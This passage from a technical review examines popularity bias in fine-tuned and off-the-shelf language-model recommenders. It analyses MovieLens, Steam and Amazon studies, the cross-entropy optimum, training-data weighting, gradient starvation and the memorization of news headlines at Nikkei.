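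This is good evidence that generating IDs favours popular items more than dense retrieval with the same model does. Tu and colleagues don't measure popularity bias directly, though, because they compare the two methods with each other and not with the toys' share of the data. In principle, dense retrieval could be recommending popular toys too rarely.

### Language models without fine-tuning

Lichtenberg and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models had less popularity bias than conventional recommenders. They gave GPT and Claude models the films that a MovieLens user had watched and asked for ten more. The conventional recommenders were UserKNN, which recommends films that similar users watched, and ItemKNN, which recommends films similar to those the user watched. The table gives each recommender's log popularity difference and the ratio of typical popularity that it implies.

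| Recommender | Log popularity difference | Ratio | HR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 0.377 | 1.46 | 0.054 |
| GPT-4 | 0.392 | 1.48 | 0.081 |
| Claude 1 | 0.565 | 1.76 | 0.057 |
| UserKNN | 0.630 | 1.88 | 0.411 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.682 | 1.98 | 0.067 |
| ItemKNN | 0.957 | 2.60 | 0.282 |

Three of the four language models had less popularity bias than both conventional methods, but all four had some. Even Claude 2.1 recommended films that were typically 46% more popular than those in the user's history.

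The language models were also far less accurate than UserKNN, which found the user's film five times as often as GPT-4 did. Poor recommendations can easily have low popularity bias, as the strongly negative score for random films shows. The language models did much better than random, but this test doesn't show whether their bias would stay low if they became as accurate as UserKNN.

The models also responded to instructions. When Lichtenberg and colleagues asked them to match the popularity of the user's usual films, Claude 2.1's score fell from 0.377 to 0.181, while GPT-4's fell only from 0.392 to 0.341. Asking for niche films overshot that level, taking GPT-4's score to −0.972 and its hit rate from 0.081 to 0.005.

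None of these models was fine-tuned on MovieLens. Any information they had about a film's popularity came from their general training, for example from how often people write about the film online. The result is useful for someone prompting an off-the-shelf model, but it is weak evidence about a model trained on a service's own logs.

### Whether fine-tuned models learn popularity

*A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) poses a stronger challenge because it tested a fine-tuned model, BIGRec. It concluded that language models have "limited capability" to absorb statistics such as popularity, because they rely so heavily on the meaning of item titles. If that were right, fine-tuning could hardly cause popularity bias.

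Their first piece of evidence is that extra data helped BIGRec less than it helped conventional recommenders. On Amazon video games, they trained each model on 1,024 examples and then on the full set of about 120,000. BIGRec's HR@10 rose from 0.033 to 0.040, while SASRec's rose from 0.004 to 0.028. They suggest that SASRec was learning the statistics and BIGRec was not using them.

Part of this has a simpler explanation. SASRec starts with no information about any game, so it performs very poorly with 1,024 examples and has much more room to improve. The dataset is also poorly suited to detecting an effect of popularity, because always recommending the most popular games gave an HR@10 of only 0.001, compared with 0.024 for the most popular films on MovieLens. A model could have learned the games' popularity perfectly and gained almost no accuracy from it.

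In their second experiment, on MovieLens, Bao and colleagues changed BIGRec's matching step so that popular films counted as closer to the generated title. Accuracy improved, especially for longer lists. They took this as a sign that the model had missed useful information about popularity.

The matching step, which fills the lower places in the list, has no information about popularity unless someone adds it. The gain for long lists may therefore come from giving the matching step this information, even if the language model had already learned it.

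Jiang and colleagues measured exposure, which is the more direct test. They fine-tuned BIGRec on 65,536 examples per dataset and divided the items into five equal groups by popularity. On both MovieLens and the games service Steam, BIGRec's first recommendation came from the most popular group too often, and its MGU was well above SASRec's. This contradicts the idea that the fine-tuned model is insensitive to popularity, although some of its preference for popular items could come from pretraining.

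Longer lists gave different results on the two datasets:

| Data | Model | MGU@1 | MGU@5 | MGU@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | BIGRec | 0.104 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| MovieLens | SASRec | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Steam | BIGRec | 0.041 | 0.059 | 0.090 |
| Steam | SASRec | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

The matching step reduced the bias on MovieLens, but on Steam it added so many unpopular games that the most popular group went from having too many places in the list to having too few. MGU doesn't show the direction of a gap, so from the table alone, BIGRec's preference for popular games would seem to grow with the length of the list.

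When Jiang and colleagues replaced embedding matching with beam search, the popularity gap in the top five grew on MovieLens but not on Steam, where the matching step had already overshot. A developer who does the same could therefore see much more popularity bias without changing the language model.

*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (Hu, 2025) tested dozens of language models, mostly without fine-tuning, on four- and ten-option multiple-choice questions about behaviour. The best model was right 75% of the time in identifying products that people often buy together. But in matching users with items according to vectors from a conventional neural recommender, no model got more than 13% right, and guessing would give 10%. Larger models did not reliably do better.

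Fine-tuning helped with the task it targeted. In a comparison using only 122 test cases, LlaRA, a model fine-tuned on music listening, picked the next artist from a short list of candidates 51% of the time, compared with 29% for Llama 3 without fine-tuning. LlaRA was worse at predicting that artist's genre (36% compared with 48%). The artist result suggests that fine-tuned models can learn and use behavioural patterns, but a test with a short list can't show which items a model would over-recommend from a full catalogue.

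### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about which conventional recommender to compare a model with, since the same model can be less biased than one and more biased than another. Lichtenberg and colleagues found less bias in the language model they tested than in ItemKNN, but ItemKNN is an easy standard to beat because it recommended films 2.6 times as popular as those users had watched. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the conventional recommender SASRec stayed within about three percentage points of the data on average, and BIGRec's first choice did much worse.

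The studies also measured different things. Bao and colleagues measured accuracy and inferred what the model had learned about popularity. Tu and colleagues looked at the single most valuable relevant item in a list of 50, which gives little information about the other 49. Yin and colleagues measured the head's share of all the places, which is closer to what most people mean by popularity bias. In judging the claim that fine-tuned recommenders give popular items too much exposure, the results from Yin, Jiang, Gao, Chiu and their colleagues should count for more than the indirect evidence from BIGRec's accuracy.

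Some differences remain unexplained. LETTER and LC-Rec both generate semantic IDs, yet one had about twice the bias of the other on the same data and metric. BIGRec's matching step corrected the bias on MovieLens but overcorrected it on Steam. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the arrangement of items in the embedding space determines which groups the matching step favours, but an engineer could not use this to predict the result for a new catalogue and would have to measure it.

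It is also unclear how much bias fine-tuning adds to what the language model already had. None of these experiments measured popularity bias in one model before and after fine-tuning, with the same users, decoding and catalogue. Bao and colleagues tested BIGRec before and after fine-tuning but reported only its accuracy, with HR@10 on MovieLens rising from 0.012 to 0.037 after training on 1,024 examples. Running both versions again and comparing their recommendations with users' histories would answer this much better than comparing GPT-4 with LC-Rec.

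## Why the training data and the likelihood objective favour frequent items

A recommender can fill its lists with popular items because it reproduces the data, in which users chose those items more often, or because it exaggerates their popularity. In the ideal case, supervised fine-tuning reproduces popularity exactly, so any exaggeration must come from a departure from that ideal, such as the way developers select training examples, or from the step that turns the model's probabilities into a list. Gao and colleagues and Yin and colleagues, however, attribute the exaggeration to the training objective.

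### The probabilities that minimize the loss

Take all the users in the training data who share the same history. Let *p(i)* be the share of them who chose item *i* next, and let *q(i)* be the probability that the model gives that item. The average cross-entropy loss over these users is

$$-\sum_i p(i)\log q(i)=-\sum_i p(i)\log p(i)+\sum_i p(i)\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which training can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far *q* is from *p*. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the data.

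Suppose 50% of these users chose A, 30% chose B and 20% chose C. A model that predicts those probabilities has an average loss of 1.030. A model that exaggerates A's lead by predicting 70%, 20% and 10% has a loss of 1.122, and one that gives each item a probability of one third has a loss of 1.099. Training therefore discourages the model from either exaggerating or flattening the differences in popularity.

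The same holds when the model generates an item as a sequence of tokens, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the item. If 40% of users chose a title that starts with "Back" and 22% chose *Back to the Future*, the loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "Back" and a combined probability of 0.55 to the remaining tokens given "Back", which multiply to 0.22.

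If a model reached this minimum and a service drew one item at random for each user from the model's probabilities, each item's share of the recommendations would match its share of the data, apart from chance, and MGU would be close to zero. Real training falls short of this minimum because hardly any two users have identical histories, so the model must generalize from similar ones, and because training stops after a limited number of steps. Real services also don't draw items at random.

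### Ranking by probability

A service normally recommends the most probable items. For the users above, a model with perfect probabilities ranks A first for every user, although only 50% of them wanted it. If each user sees two items, A and B each get half of the exposure and C gets none.

Recommending A to everyone is the most accurate choice, with a hit rate of 50%. Drawing one item at random from the same probabilities gives only 38% (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Selecting models by hit rate alone therefore also favours those that over-recommend popular items.

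The size of the effect depends on how well the histories separate the users. Suppose the same 100 users fall into three groups that the model can recognize:

| Group | Users | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 6 | 21 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The totals are the same as before, but the model now ranks A first for 50 users, B for 30 and C for 20. Exposure matches the data exactly, and the hit rate rises to 73%. Better personalization can remove the excess exposure without a correction for popularity.

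Fine-tuning can make a model rely more on the task description than on the user's history. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?*, masked different parts of the prompt and measured how much the model's output changed. Before fine-tuning, the description and the history had about equal influence. Afterwards, the description had 4.7 times as much influence as the history on Amazon toys and 6.6 times as much on clothing. Their explanation is that the same description appears in every training example, whereas any particular item in a history appears in few, so the model learns the more frequent association.

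Wang and colleagues also replaced the history with "N/A", scored every item and divided the items into five equal groups by score. The highest-scoring group accounted for about 20% of users' real choices but nearly 80% of the model's first recommendations, and that share grew during training. These items can't simply be the most popular ones, because they make up a fifth of the catalogue and draw only about a fifth of users' choices. Wang and colleagues treat this fault as separate from popularity bias, but it still matters here because a model that makes little use of histories gives similar probabilities to very different users, and ranking then gives those users the same items.

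Ranking alone can't explain the results in the previous section. Conventional recommenders also rank items, yet SASRec's lists stayed much closer to the data than BIGRec's first choice did. If ranking accounts for the difference, BIGRec must separate users less well than SASRec does. Drawing one random item per user from each model's probabilities would help to check this. If the draws match the item frequencies in the data but the ranked lists don't, the excess of popular items comes from ranking rather than the training loss.

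### Selected and weighted training data

Developers often give some examples more weight than others, by repeating them, sampling them more often or multiplying their loss. If *w(i)* is the weight on examples whose target is item *i*, the loss becomes

$$-\sum_i w(i)\,p(i)\log q(i)$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy with *w(i)p(i)* in place of *p(i)*, apart from a constant factor. Its minimum is therefore at

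$$q(i)=\frac{w(i)\,p(i)}{\sum_j w(j)\,p(j)}$$

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives the same result for language models trained on reward-weighted examples. The model learns to imitate the weighted data, whatever the original data looked like.

For two items that users chose 90% and 10% of the time, common weights give these targets:

| Weight on each example | Popular item | Niche item |
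|---|---|---|
| Item's frequency | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Equal weights | 90% | 10% |
| Inverse square root of frequency | 75% | 25% |
| Inverse of frequency | 50% | 50% |

Few developers would deliberately weight examples by frequency, since the number of examples already reflects it, but they can do it by accident. An engagement weight based on an item's total views or sales counts popularity a second time, and a model trained with it will show a ratio of about 99:1 even if training works perfectly.

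Filtering gives each training example a weight of 0 or 1. Suppose a developer keeps only examples whose target has enough reviews, and 90% of the examples for popular items pass but only 30% of those for niche items. A 90:10 split between popular and niche examples then becomes 81:3, so the popular items' share rises to 96%. The extreme case is removing rare items altogether, as Gao and colleagues did when they prepared their CD data. Removed items have a target probability of zero, and if the decoder permits only titles from the filtered catalogue, the model can't recommend them at all.

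The formula for the loss can also introduce weights. Gao and colleagues write the loss as an average over the tokens in an item's title. Taken literally, this weights each example by 1/*T*, where *T* is the title's length in tokens, so shorter titles get more weight. If users choose a two-token title and an eight-token title equally often, the loss is lowest when the model gives the short one a probability of 80%. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch avoids most of this effect, and semantic IDs of equal length avoid it completely.

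In the stage that links codes to products, Shopify trains its model with extra passes on best-sellers. Based on the counts that Kangaspunta and colleagues report, and assuming one record per product, the model is trained on best-sellers about seven times as often as on each of the other products. Best-sellers are about 4% of the catalogue but about 23% of the examples. However, the extra training may not affect the recommendations. When Kangaspunta and colleagues removed all the product data from a shorter training run, recommendation recall hardly changed (0.2096 with the data and 0.2099 without it), but they didn't report which products the two models recommended.

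Popularity more directly affects the examples that Shopify creates for search. The existing search system proposes products for a real query, a language model rates their relevance, and the developers combine that rating with a quality score based partly on popularity and shop sales. Products whose combined score is above one threshold count as clicks, those above a higher threshold count as purchases, and the rest are left out of the example. Of two equally relevant products, the better-selling one can therefore become a target while the other is left out. A product that the existing system never proposes cannot become a target.

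A later experiment at Shopify suggests that models do follow the weights. Kangaspunta and colleagues fine-tuned a search model on products above a score threshold, weighting them by a judge's score. Relevance according to the judge rose from 0.281 to 0.293, while the share of real purchases among the top ten results fell from 0.284 to 0.277. Some of the fall may not matter to users, because the purchase data leave out products that people might have bought if they had seen them.

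The choice of training examples can also favour items that are less familiar to the user. Shopify's buyers mostly interact next with items they have already seen, so the company added examples that contain only a buyer's first purchases of a product, from a merchant or in a category. Together with shorter histories, this raised recall for products new to the buyer by about 10%. This doesn't show that popularity bias fell, because a product that is new to one buyer may still be a bestseller.

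When another model supplies the examples, *p* describes that model's choices instead of users'. *Rank-GRPO* (2025) trains a conversational recommender on lists that a larger teacher model helped to create. Preparing these lists includes correcting popularity bias inherited from the teacher. A multiplier and an offset for each item's score are learned to maximize the probability of the items users liked. Each list then contains the items with the highest adjusted scores.

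Hasani and colleagues also trained on a teacher model's output at Instacart, after filtering it for quality. The filter raised one student model's precision from 0.905 to 0.914, but they don't report whether it removed niche keywords more often than common ones. Comparing keyword frequencies before and after filtering would be an easy way to check.

Even unfiltered logs depend on what an earlier system showed. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, warn that repeatedly retraining a recommender on its own logs can make niche items disappear first. Suppose the model in the earlier example shows A to everyone. Half of the users accept it, and the other half choose as before. The new log has A at 75%, B at 15% and C at 10%. The next model can match this log perfectly, with an MGU of zero against it, and still give A 75% when only 50% of users would have chosen it without the recommendation.

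### Few examples for each tail item

In the invented catalogue from the first section, users chose A 400 times and J 8 times. Suppose J's 8 choices came from 16 fans, each of whom chooses it half of the time. If the model can recognize the fans, it gives J a probability of 50% for them and may rank it first. If it can't, its best prediction is J's overall share, 0.8%, for all 1,000 users. The expected number of choices is 8 in both cases, so J's average probability is correct. But in the second case J is at the bottom of every ranking, so no one sees it.

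A model often can't learn who likes a tail item from eight examples, but it can learn a good deal about who likes A from 400. This worsens the ranking effect for tail items. It also means that checking whether average probabilities match the data won't reveal the problem.

Sharing tokens with a popular title helps a rare one only until the two titles diverge. *Back to the Future* and *Back to School* diverge after "Back to". If 40 training examples continue with "the" and 2 with "School", the model has only two examples from which to learn which users want *Back to School*, and it may assign "School" a probability of about 5% for every user.

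Adding training data doesn't always solve this. *An LLM-powered Agentic Recommendation System for Connected TV Content Discovery* (2026) reports that relevance for niche topics stopped improving even after the developers added more examples. The developers suspected that the semantic IDs were the cause. The ten most common first tokens covered 80% of the items for basketball but only 20% for Hello Kitty, because the brand appears on clothing, food, decorations and much else. The sum of the first tokens' squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, was 0.117 for basketball and 0.021 for Hello Kitty, equivalent to items spread evenly over about 9 and 48 first tokens.

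If both topics had the same number of examples, each Hello Kitty token would therefore get about a fifth as many as each basketball token. Across 902 topics, the most scattered kinds of topic also had the lowest relevance. This supports the suspicion but doesn't prove it, since brands and celebrities could be harder to recommend for other reasons.

### Preferences from pretraining

The titles of famous films appear far more often in a language model's pretraining data than those of obscure ones, so the model tends to assign them higher probabilities before fine-tuning begins. A short fine-tuning run may leave some of this difference in place.

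In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026), a language model predicted whether a user would play or skip an item. It predicted three times as many plays as actually occurred before fine-tuning, and 1.79 times as many afterwards. A choice between two answers is much easier to calibrate than a choice among thousands of titles, so a recommender could keep more of its preferences from before fine-tuning.

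Long training can erase much of what a model learned before. At Shopify, 30,000 training steps on shop data alone reduced a small model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 65% to 25%, the level of guessing. One could reasonably expect preferences for famous titles to fade too, although Kangaspunta and colleagues didn't test this.

Pretraining also matters less for models that generate semantic IDs. Shopify's model starts all code tokens from the same vector, so no product begins with an advantage. LC-Rec also generates semantic IDs, and it had some of the most lopsided results in the previous section. Its fine-tuning includes tasks that link codes to item descriptions, which might carry over some preference for well-known products from pretraining, but pretraining is unlikely to be the main cause of its bias.

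### The gradient starvation argument

Yin and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation that does blame the loss. The model represents each code token *c* by a vector *e_c* and the user's history by a vector *X*. The inner product of the two determines the token's probability *P(c)*. In simplified notation, the average training update to the token's vector is

$$\Delta e_c\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{1}[c\text{ is the target}]-P(c))\,X\big]$$

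The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when *c* is the correct token and 0 otherwise. The update moves *c*'s vector towards the user's history in proportion to 1 − *P(c)* when *c* is correct, and away from it in proportion to *P(c)* when another token is correct.

A token that belongs only to tail items is rarely correct. Yin and colleagues therefore treat the indicator as zero, which leaves only the negative part. They conclude that training keeps pushing tail tokens away from users' preferences, an effect they call gradient starvation.

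The trouble is that the negative part becomes small as well. For item J, treated as a single token that is correct in 8 of 1,000 examples, the totals are easy to compute if the differences between histories are ignored:

| Model's probability for J | Upward push | Downward push | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 99.2 | −92.0 |
| 0.8% | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 0.4% | 8.0 | 4.0 | +4.0 |

If all ten items start at 10%, training correctly pushes J down hard, because only 0.8% of users chose it. Once J reaches 0.8%, the upward and downward pushes cancel. If it falls below 0.8%, training pushes it back up. The approximation leaves out the small upward push that stops the fall, so it can't show where J ends up.

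The next step in the argument has a similar gap. Yin and colleagues claim that wherever head and tail tokens compete, the model exaggerates the head token's advantage by a factor greater than 1. But their derivation assumes that training has already converged to a skewed state, which is the point in question. They then multiply these factors along the code. If a tail item faces three such competitions and the factor is 2 each time, its probability falls to an eighth of what it should be. That calculation is sound if the factors exceed 1, and it is a reason to examine bias across code tokens separately.

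Starvation may still describe an early phase of training. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) showed that plain gradient descent learns rare classes slowly. In the paper's simplest example, each step multiplies the remaining error for class *k* by 1 − απ_k, where α is the step size and π_k is the class's share of the data. With α = 1, ten steps reduce the error for an item with A's 40% share to 0.6% of its starting value. For an item with J's 0.8% share, 92% of the error remains after ten steps and almost none after 1,000.

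Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Kunstner and colleagues found that this greatly reduces the problem. When they trained a small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam improved predictions for all frequency groups. In an image test, half of the data came from 10 common classes and the other half from about 10,000 classes with five examples each. The model trained with gradient descent learned almost nothing about the rare classes, while the one trained with Adam did learn them.

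Yin and colleagues trained their own model with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so it is less likely to show the severe starvation seen with gradient descent. However, Kunstner and colleagues measured the loss on training data, and a model can fit five training examples of a rare item without being able to predict who else will want it.

A phase of this kind would explain one of Yin and colleagues' results. On video game data, the average popularity of Ghost's recommendations rose sharply in the first two training passes and then fell, while accuracy peaked at the fourth pass. Because Ghost is the corrected model, this is only indirect evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

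Han and colleagues argue that if the bias is temporary, stopping training early could make it last. Their theoretical study concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the tokens in a user's history. Frequent tokens get higher scores early in training, and the model exponentiates scores to get weights. A token that appears twice as often as another and scores 1 higher therefore gets about 5.4 times as much weight, instead of twice as much.

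Their proof assumes that later training doesn't fully undo the early advantage, which they acknowledge is difficult to prove in general. They expect this to hold because rare tokens contribute little to the average loss, so a developer who stops training when the average levels off may stop before the model has learned them. This is plausible, and developers can check it by comparing tail items' average probabilities with their shares of the data at several points in training.

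The most direct evidence against starvation as the main cause comes from Yin and colleagues, who designed a loss term to counteract starvation. When they used that term without their new item codes, the hit rate for tail items was 0.0095, the same as for an ordinary LC-Rec model with four-token codes. MGU was slightly worse (0.306 against 0.289), and average popularity was higher (358 against 268). The two models may differ in other ways, and a better-designed term might work. But if starvation were the main cause, a term that targets it should have helped at least a little.

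### A test without user histories

Gao and colleagues tested the learned probabilities almost directly. They fine-tuned a model on 1,500 film titles, in which popular films appeared more often, and asked it to recommend a film without giving it any history or examples. They then generated as many recommendations as there were training examples and compared how often each film appeared in the two sets.

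Every prompt is the same, so differences between users have no effect, and the ideal model would produce each title as often as it appears in the training data. The table compares the original model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and Flower, the method that Gao and colleagues propose.

| Model | KL, data to output | KL, output to data | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20.2 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
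| After fine-tuning | 5.1 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Flower | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

All three measures are zero for a perfect match. In this test, fine-tuning greatly reduced the mismatch with the data left by pretraining, but a substantial mismatch remained. In a smaller version of the test with 100 titles, the original model concentrated on a few films, and the fine-tuned model produced popular titles too often.

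The figure of 5.1 needs some care because KL divergence from the data to the output uses the logarithm of each title's share of the data divided by its share of the output. If the model never produces a title, that ratio is infinite unless the zero is replaced with a small number, and the choice of number can change the result a lot. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing both distributions with their average. The fine-tuned model is also well behind Flower on this measure, so the gap isn't just due to how the KL calculation handles missing titles.

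Coverage is easier to interpret. In a similar comparison, Yu, Niu and colleagues report that CFlower, a modified version of Flower, produced 1,229 of the target titles, with an overlap of 0.854. The overlap is the number of titles in both the target and output sets divided by the number in either, so about 210 titles were either targets that CFlower missed or titles it produced that weren't targets. *Improving LLM-Based Recommenders with Conservative Generative Flow Networks* warns that training objectives like Flower's can put probability on outputs that the logged data don't support.

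A larger uncertainty is how Gao and colleagues sampled the titles, because they give no decoding settings for this test. They must have used some randomness, since always taking the most probable token would produce the same title every time. But many language models have default settings that sharpen the distribution, so the output can look biased even when the model has learned the data exactly. Suppose a model has learned that titles A, B and C have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. A temperature of 0.7 changes these to 57%, 28% and 15%. If the decoder then keeps only the most probable options that together reach 80%, it drops C and produces A 67% of the time and B 33% of the time.

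Flower's result makes it less likely that decoding alone explains the popularity bias. If Gao and colleagues used the same settings for all the models, heavy truncation would have removed rare titles from Flower's output too, and its divergence would probably have been higher. More likely, the fine-tuned model's own probabilities were skewed, and decoding perhaps added to the bias.

The skew suggests that training stopped before the model had fully fitted the data, or that some of the model's earlier tendencies remained. Gao and colleagues attribute the skew to overfitting caused by the cross-entropy loss, but that explanation doesn't fit this test. The model's target was the training data itself, so a model that had memorized the data perfectly would have scored zero.

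A developer could settle the question without sampling by giving the model the same prompt, computing the probability of each of the 1,500 titles from its tokens, and comparing those probabilities with the titles' shares of the training data. If they agree, the decoder caused the mismatch. If they differ, repeating the comparison after more training would show whether the skew is temporary.

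## How repeated titles, themes and keywords become default answers

When a model learns to write titles, each choice in the log adds another copy of the chosen title to the training text. Language models are more likely to memorize text that appears often, and they can later reproduce it. A memorized title could then become a default answer that the model generates for many users whose histories have little in common.

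Themes and keywords repeat even more than titles, because many items share them. Suppose a grocery shop's log contains 500 purchases:

| Keyword | Products | Purchases of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| Oat milk | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Tea | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Cheese | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Miso | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The oat milk is the bestselling product, with 20% of purchases, and no single pasta has more than 4%. But "pasta" is by far the most frequent keyword, with 48%. With little information about a user, a model that recommends products would favour the oat milk, while a model that writes keywords would favour "pasta".

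Item-level metrics can miss a bias towards a theme. If the keyword model wrote "pasta" for everyone and the shop showed its 12 pastas equally often, the average popularity of the recommended products would be 20. Recommending products in proportion to their frequency in the log would give an average of 33.8, so the model would seem to favour unpopular products. Evaluators therefore also need to count the keywords.

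Real catalogues are similarly uneven. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) sorted books into 25 themes by their descriptions, and about a fifth of the themes covered 52% of the books. Popularity was also uneven across themes. Crime thrillers and vampire fantasy were over-represented among the popular books, while cozy mysteries and space adventures were under-represented. A theme's frequency in a log depends on both how many items it has and how often people choose each one.

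### One headline for 13% of prompts

Ishihara tested whether memorization could explain the narrow range of headlines that the Nikkei model generated. The model was Llama 3 8B, trained on data from about 20 million browsing sessions in January 2023. Ishihara prompted it with 193,815 headlines that readers had opened first in a session. The reference for each prompt was the headline that readers most often opened next. The model generated one headline per prompt with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

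The table also includes a second model, which Ishihara trained on data without repeated targets.

| Measure | Reference | Original model | Model without repeated targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct headlines | 101,026 | 20,689 | 39,479 |
| Entropy | 9.15 | 7.17 | 7.22 |
| Concentration (Gini-based) | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.890 |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Exact matches with the reference | – | 2,461 | 81 |

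Entropy falls from the reference to the original model by as much as it would if a set of equally common headlines shrank to about a quarter of its size, if the unit is bits, or to a seventh, if Ishihara used natural logarithms.

The actual outputs were much narrower than the reference, which already keeps only the most common next headline for each prompt. A model that had learned the log perfectly would rank that headline first, so ranking by probability can't explain this gap on its own.

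The most extreme case is a headline about whether people's decisions are really their own. The model generated the same garbled version of it 25,840 times, or for 13% of prompts, with the first 21 characters correct and a meaningless ending. It did so both after a story about Lunar New Year travel in China and after one about staff numbers at Twitter.

The real headline appeared second in only 3,103 of the 20 million sessions, so it was the most common next headline for at most 3,103 prompts. The model generated the garbled version more than eight times that often. A service that checks titles against its catalogue would discard the garbled version before readers saw it, but would then need another recommendation for 13% of prompts.

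### Whether memorization is the cause

Ishihara's explanation is that the model memorizes frequent headlines more strongly and then generates them after more prompts. To test this, Ishihara gave each output two scores. The verbatim score counts how many characters at the start match the reference. The approximate score is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the reference, scaled so that 1 is a perfect match.

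| Correlation | Verbatim score | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| With the reference headline's frequency (log) | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| With how often the model generated the headline (log) | 0.20 | 0.31 |

All four correlations are in the expected direction, but they are modest. Each score shares only 4% to 11% of its variance with frequency (the squared correlation). Headline length made little difference, with correlations of 0.02 and −0.12.

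These scores are also a flawed measure of memorization. They compare each output with the reference for that prompt, so a headline that the model recites after the wrong prompt scores close to zero. A correct prediction scores highly even if the model inferred it from the reader's interests. If a model generated headline X after every prompt for a reason other than memorization, X would match whenever it was the reference, and no other headline would ever match. X would then look both strongly memorized and frequently generated.

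Some of the highest verbatim scores come from a three-part series on golf practice, whose headlines differ only in the part number. The reference headlines had appeared only 10 or 11 times as second articles, and the model could have copied most of their text from the prompt without having memorized it.

The narrowing could also come from uncertainty. If three readers start with the same obscure article and then open three different ones, the next article is hard to predict from the log, and a widely read headline is a reasonable guess. The original model matched the reference for only 1.3% of prompts, so it was often uncertain. But the headline given for 13% of prompts came second in only about one of every 6,400 sessions, which makes it a poor guess. It may have been more common later in sessions, which the model also trained on. If not, something besides popularity must have helped make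 it a default.

A more direct test would give the model the first few words of a headline, without any browsing history, and check whether it can finish the headline. If the model has memorized frequent headlines, it should complete them better than rare ones of similar length.

Ishihara tried to break the link between frequency and memorization with a second model. Its training data contained only the first two headlines of each session, and no headline appeared as a target more than once. Both memorization scores fell, and their correlations with generation frequency dropped to 0.07 and 0.04. The model generated nearly twice as many distinct headlines, but entropy hardly changed, so most of the additional headlines must have appeared rarely. The outputs also became more alike in meaning.

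Removing the duplicates cut the data to 193,860 sessions, about a hundredth of the original. The model therefore had far fewer examples and training steps, and exact matches fell from 2,461 to 81. Less training also reduces memorization, so the test can't separate its effect from that of removing repetition. Ishihara notes that a random sample of the same size, with duplicates left in, would have been a fair comparison. It can't be run now because the original logs are no longer available.

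The Nikkei results are good evidence that a fine-tuned model can turn a headline into a default answer, but weaker evidence that memorization is the cause. They come from one model and one month of news. Greedy decoding gives only one answer per prompt, so a service that samples headlines or shows a longer list might see less repetition.

### Memorized steps between items

Models that write item codes can repeat which item followed another in their training data, though they don't repeat headlines. In *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Amazon data for sports, toys and beauty products. For each test user, they listed up to 50 items that most often came directly after any of the user's past items in the training data, then counted how many of the model's top five recommendations were on that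 list.

Qwen relied on the list more than TIGER, which starts from random weights, on all three datasets. The difference remained when Kim and colleagues enlarged TIGER to 1.4 billion parameters or took steps to limit overfitting in Qwen. A Qwen model that started from random weights relied on the list much less than the pretrained one and was closer to TIGER. This links the behaviour to pretraining, although Kim and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove pretraining causes it.

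Repeating such steps from one item to the next differs from popularity bias, because each item has its own successors. But popular items follow many different items, which gives them an advantage when the counts are added up. Suppose a user has bought a tent, a stove and a lamp. In the training data, a bestselling water bottle came directly after each of these 5 times, while a fuel canister came directly after only the stove, 9 times. The bottle leads by 15 to 9, even though the canister has the strongest link to any single item the user bought.

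Kim and colleagues don't report how popular the repeated items were. In five of six comparisons, they found that Qwen's advantage over TIGER was larger for users whose next item was on the list. The overall trend held among users whose next items were similarly popular, so memorized steps seem to matter separately from popularity.

Models can also memorize recommendation data before fine-tuning. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites memorization rates of 81% for GPT-4 and 13% for the largest Llama 3.1 model on the public MovieLens-1M data. In experiments on public data, it is hard to distinguish what a model memorized during fine-tuning from what it had already memorized. The private browsing logs Ishihara used avoid most of this problem.

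### Themes, keywords and queries

Few studies directly measure popular themes or keywords in the outputs of fine-tuned models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) come closest in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini Pro for a short-video service with billions of users. They first grouped the videos into 761 topics with roughly equal traffic and described each topic with keywords. The model receives two topics a user has watched and writes the keywords of a new one.

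Wang, Ma and colleagues trained one model on each of two sets of 7,610 examples. One set was a random sample from about 250,000 successful moves to a new topic in the service's logs. The other had exactly 10 examples for each target topic. They ran both models on all 579,121 possible pairs of topics. If the outputs were spread evenly, each topic would appear 761 times. The model trained on the random sample generated a few topics extremely often. The model trained on the balanced set had no such dominant topics, and fewer topics were very rare.

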